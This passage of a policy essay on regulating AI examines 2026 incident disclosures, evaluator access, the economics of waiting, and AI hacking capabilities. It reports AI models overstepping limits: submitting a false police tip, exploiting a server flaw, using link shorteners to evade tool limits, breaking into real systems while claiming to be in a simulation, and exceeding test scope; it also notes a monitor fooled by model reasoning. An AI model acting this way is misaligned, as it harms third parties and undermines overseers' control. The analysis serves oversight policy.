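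In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements for the 737 MAX. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of about $244 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam.

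*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police were angry about the delay. They could hardly have discovered the incident themselves, because nothing in their records showed that an AI had written the tip. They depended entirely on Anthropic to find the incident and disclose it, which SB 53 probably did not require the company to do.

Anthropic described the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic said that the impact was minimal and that it had told each agency involved.

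This disclosure was useful because outsiders would probably not have found most of these cases. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the disclosure did not include the number of incidents, the share of runs affected or the number of reviewed transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a task). Without these figures, a regulator can't tell whether Claude does such things once in a thousand runs or once in ten million.

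A company can also miss things when it is trying to find them. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Preparing for an outside investigation then exposed a gap in the search. In August, while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January.

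Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it called the break-ins closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After more analysis, the company concluded that Claude had been biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence against it, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs. The revised explanation was more worrying and less flattering to the company. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a regulator who had closed the case in July would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

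The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The four incidents involved seven runs, so someone reading 10,000 random transcripts would have had about a 1 in 7,000 chance of seeing any of them. Checking records on this scale requires automated tools, and Anthropic used Claude itself to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan. Those tools can also fail. When Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the most serious incident, the monitor concluded from the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated.

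Outsiders found some of the year's other incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills when the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). In September a group called Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Outsiders could find the posts because the wiki was public, but they are much less likely to notice something that happens on a company's own servers.

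### The OpenAI dismissals

On the day Anthropic published its October disclosure, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

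The researchers disagreed. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems could still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

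The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can legitimately punish staff for leaking secrets, and OpenAI may be unable to give details without revealing more secrets. But other employees now know that dealing with an evaluator can end in dismissal, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which conduct it considered unacceptable. Cautious people will tell evaluators less, even if the firings were fair. The researchers said they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement.

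Whistleblower laws may not protect staff who talk to private evaluators. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it, but it does not mention private evaluators. Most useful conversations with an evaluator are also more routine than whistleblowing, such as explaining why a test result looks odd. A written agreement about what staff may discuss would protect them better. Anthropic's agreement with METR over the break-ins, for example, allows its employees to share confidential information.

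### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since given outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

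| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they can examine | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| What the company can hold back | It can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| What they are likely to find | Problems nobody thought to ask about, such as a skipped test | Detailed answers to agreed questions, from groups with different methods |
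| What the public may not learn | The evidence behind METR's conclusions | Problems outside the scope, or findings in time to affect a release |

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

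METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could also disclose these removals, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. After a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing material because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

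Readers therefore have to trust METR. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they shouldn't, because METR is too small and too close to the industry, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism about authority is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

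Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An evaluator that hopes for more of this business has a reason to soften its criticism.

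### When a company's own evidence has been dependable

American power stations are a more encouraging example. Since the mid-1990s, large ones have had to measure their sulphur dioxide emissions with instruments in the chimney and send the readings to the EPA. The company runs the instruments, but they must pass regular accuracy tests. If an instrument stops working, the company has to fill the gap with estimates that become less favourable to it as the gap gets longer. A station that emits more than its permits allow pays an automatic penalty for every excess ton. The EPA can check the readings by computer because they all arrive in the same format.

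Nobody knows how to measure the danger of an AI model directly, the way an instrument in a chimney measures pollution. But a regulator could still copy the rule about missing data. If a company couldn't show whether a test had been cut off from the internet, the regulator could assume that it hadn't been. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to find the overlooked transcripts sooner.

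Outside evaluators still need a developer's permission to evaluate its AI. In September the MP Liam Byrne raised reports that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A law could require such access, and could give people inside the company who talk to evaluators the same protection as people who report to the government.

The penalties for concealment are also small. The state laws set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation. If one in ten hidden incidents came to light, a company facing that maximum would expect to pay $100,000 for each incident it hid, probably far less than a delayed release would cost. The White House has recommended leniency for prompt reports, but this can help only if hiding an incident costs much more than reporting it.

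Government examiners with a legal duty of secrecy could read the commercially sensitive evidence that companies redact. Regulators would need enough skilled examiners to read and understand it all. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents, but it has only a few dozen safety staff to read them.

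## Whether there is time to learn from mistakes

A regulator with rough estimates and incomplete company records can still do well if the first serious failure is survivable and people correct its cause quickly. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, less than five months after the first, killed 157 people. With AI, regulators also need the evidence before the technology is too entrenched to change, the problem Collingridge described.

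### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible decision should pass a stricter test than a reversible one. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development can't be undone, whereas preserving the land keeps both options open. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. A calculation that compares only "develop now" with "never develop" leaves out this value.

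The same reasoning applies to a new technology. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 1.5 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it will at some point cause a single loss of 1,000. Releasing it now is worth

2 × 10 − 0.015 × 1,000 = 5.

A permanent ban is worth 0, so release looks like the right choice. But suppose the regulator could wait one period and learn for certain whether the technology is dangerous. There is a 98.5 percent chance of good news, followed by one period of benefits, so waiting is worth

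0.985 × 10 = 9.85.

That is almost twice as much as releasing now, even though waiting gives up half the benefits.

If the regulator learns nothing by waiting, the danger is the same in the second period, but only one period of benefits is left. Releasing the technology then would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the regulator would do better to keep it off the market and get 0. In that case, it should have released the technology at the start.

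Most research falls somewhere in between. Suppose a test never condemns a safe technology and catches a dangerous one with probability *d*. Waiting for the result and releasing whatever passes is worth

10 × (1 − 0.015*d*) − 1,000 × 0.015 × (1 − *d*) = 14.85*d* − 5.

This is more than 5 only if *d* is above about 67 percent. A test that caught half of all dangerous technologies would not justify the delay, although it would be much better than no test.

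Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But much of the evidence about a new technology comes only from using it, so a regulator may prefer a limited trial. The last two rows of this table assume that the regulator gives a tenth of users the technology in the first period and learns for certain from the result.

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
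| Release now | 5 |
| Wait, with a test that catches every danger | 9.85 |
| Wait, with a test that catches 80% | 6.88 |
| Wait, with a test that catches 50% | 2.43 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 |
| Limited trial that risks a tenth of the loss | 9.35 |
| Limited trial that risks the whole loss | −4.15 |

A limited trial is nearly as good as a perfect test when the damage is proportional to the number of users. This is the argument for sandboxes and other adaptive regulation. If a single user could cause the entire loss, the trial is worse than a ban.

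Delay can also do irreversible harm. Patients may die before a cure reaches them, or a less careful developer may take the lead. In this example, if the harm from waiting exceeded 4.85, releasing now would be better than waiting, even for a perfect test. With the 80 percent test, the limit falls to 1.88. The theory therefore favours delay only when people will use the time to learn something, so the value of a pause like Anthropic's six-week training delay depends largely on what the company learns or repairs in those weeks.

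### When the largest losses dominate the sum

The example assumes that the regulator knows both the size of the loss and its probability. In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that a cost-benefit analysis of climate change might depend mostly on catastrophes nobody has observed, because the distribution of possible damage has a fat tail. A fat tail means that losses become rarer only slowly as they get larger.

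These invented figures show why that matters. In every row, the chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1 percent a year. The rows differ only in how much rarer a loss becomes when it is ten times as large. Each cell gives the expected yearly loss from accidents of a given size.

| A loss ten times as large is | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | $1–10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
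| 100 times rarer | $18 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | $0.02 million |
| 10 times rarer | $23 million | $23 million | $23 million | $23 million |
| 5 times rarer | $23 million | $46 million | $93 million | $186 million |

An analyst can safely ignore the largest accidents in the first row. In the last row they contribute more than all other accidents combined, although a loss above $1 trillion has only a 1 in 12,500 chance each year. A short record can't show which row is right, because in all three rows most decades would pass without even a $1 billion loss.

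Weitzman's own result was more extreme. Scientists have limited data for estimating how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and Weitzman showed that this kind of uncertainty can itself produce a fat tail. He also assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people get closer to having nothing. Under these assumptions, the amount society should give up today to guarantee a little consumption in the future is infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He concluded that analysts can get a finite answer only by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, and that the answer may then depend mainly on a limit for which they have little evidence. He did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate.

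The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are willing to pay almost anything to reduce a tiny chance of ruin. They evidently aren't, since governments spend modest sums on watching for asteroids. When Nordhaus tried extreme assumptions in his own climate model, an economic catastrophe occurred only if the climate was very sensitive, damage rose steeply and governments failed to respond. If the climate proved more sensitive than expected, governments could cut emissions faster. Weitzman doubted that they could correct course in time, because much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries.

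Nordhaus was right that the infinite result depends on implausible preferences. But the worst case still matters when it is limited. If $10 trillion were the largest possible loss in the last row of the table, accidents above $1 trillion would still account for more than half of the expected total. The argument about correcting course is weaker for AI, because climate scientists can watch temperatures rise over decades, while AI developers release significantly better models every few months.

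In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI is likely to produce black swans, Nassim Taleb's term for events with extreme effects that people fail to predict and then find easy to explain. Kolt's reasons are that new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and that developers would bear only a small part of the harm.

Kolt wants cost-benefit analysis to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but doesn't say how much. The proposal draws on Sunstein's view that maximin is useful when nobody can assign probabilities. But Kolt opposes pursuing safety regardless of the consequences, partly because heavy restrictions could hold back tools that would make AI safer.

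Kolt proposes a way to test the rules themselves. An agency could pay members of the public to report flaws in high-risk AI systems, randomly offer different groups different rewards, and compare what they found. It could then plant flaws in some of the systems and count how many people reported them. The agency would learn whether its warning system worked before it had to rely on it. Kolt also recommends using several unrelated safeguards, so that one mistaken assumption doesn't defeat them all.

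### The hacking warnings of 2026

Hacking is a good test of how fast governments can learn about a danger from AI, since researchers can measure the ability in simulated networks. The main steps this year were:

| Date | Days since the warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it |
| Later in April | Fewer than 23 | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the model had taken over a small test network |
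| 30 April | 23 | AISI reported that an OpenAI model had done the same |
| 2 June | 56 | President Trump signed an order on voluntary government access before release |
| 1 August | 116 | Deadline for the framework that the order required |
| 24 November | 231 | Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
| 1 December | 238 | AISI reported that two models had taken over its hardest test network |

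Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic gave the model only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first.

AISI quickly checked the company's account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model could break into a well-defended company.

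The restriction applied to one company's model, and rivals were close behind. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level in AISI's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. By late June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) described the American, British and other allied cyber agencies as believing that nobody could keep such abilities from malicious users any longer.

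Many security specialists thought the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that early fears were "looking overstated" after a month. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a mixed conclusion. It found a clear jump in the ability to exploit known flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible range three to 13 months). It also found that some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

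The evidence on finding new flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

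Evidence of actual harm took longer to appear. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

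This doesn't settle whether the April warning was right. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that the agency attributed their lower costs largely to ready-made tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public would have done little to stop them. But in May, after only a month without a disaster, it was far too early to conclude that the danger wasn't real.

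AISI also built a much harder test network, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). By the zero-event formula, that rules out a success rate below about 78 percent on this network.

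The test differed from an attack on a real company. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no person or AI responded to the attack, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users. Even so, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

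### Eight weeks against four years

President Trump signed his order eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Federal rules normally take far longer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. It later found that workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, though the governor had vetoed a broader bill the year before.

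The order was fast partly because it required little of companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design, within 60 days, a framework under which developers could choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It also said that this part of the order did not authorise mandatory licensing. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier version had asked for 90 days, and that the administration dropped it two weeks before the signing, after complaints from industry.

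A White House official said the agencies met their deadline. The framework doesn't clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model and excludes open models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Open models are one of the main sources of cheap hacking help that the NCSC identified in November. Such gaps are harder to fix when outsiders can't read the text. In September a coalition that included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, 2026).

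AISI, which was measuring the danger, also struggled to keep up. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February, and that the spring's models then exceeded that pace too. Experts took five months to build the hardest test network, and the models beat it the first time AISI tried them. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

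An ordinary four-year rulemaking started on 7 April 2026 would finish in 2030. If hacking abilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, they would double about ten times by then, a roughly thousandfold increase. Nobody knows whether that pace will last, but a rule based on the abilities that existed when the rulemaking started would probably be useless long before it took effect.

Officials move much faster when they already have the power to act. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the US government used existing export controls when it took two Anthropic models off the market in June. A legislature that wants officials to respond quickly to a future test result would have to grant them the power beforehand.

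### Dangers without partial failures

Mistakes in responding to hacking are unusually easy to learn from and correct. Criminals attack organisations constantly, so officials can notice a change within months. Most victims survive, and defenders can learn from each attack what to repair. The NCSC said established security practices could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A government that had done nothing until November would have lost valuable time but could still have acted in December.

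An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control might leave no second chance. Researchers can test for some steps that would lead to such a disaster, like a model deceiving its operators. But they can't stage the whole disaster in a harmless copy of the world, the way AISI used a copy of a company network. They can also misread warnings, as NASA's managers did with the space shuttle's eroded seals.

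Even for hacking, nobody can say how many attacks Anthropic's restriction prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened if it had released the model to everyone in April 2026. For a danger with no partial failures, a regulator wouldn't even have attack figures, and even a small trial would risk the whole loss, as in the last row of the table of options. With the numbers in that example, waiting is better than immediate release only if tests done beforehand would catch at least two thirds of dangerous systems, and nobody has measured what share today's tests would catch.
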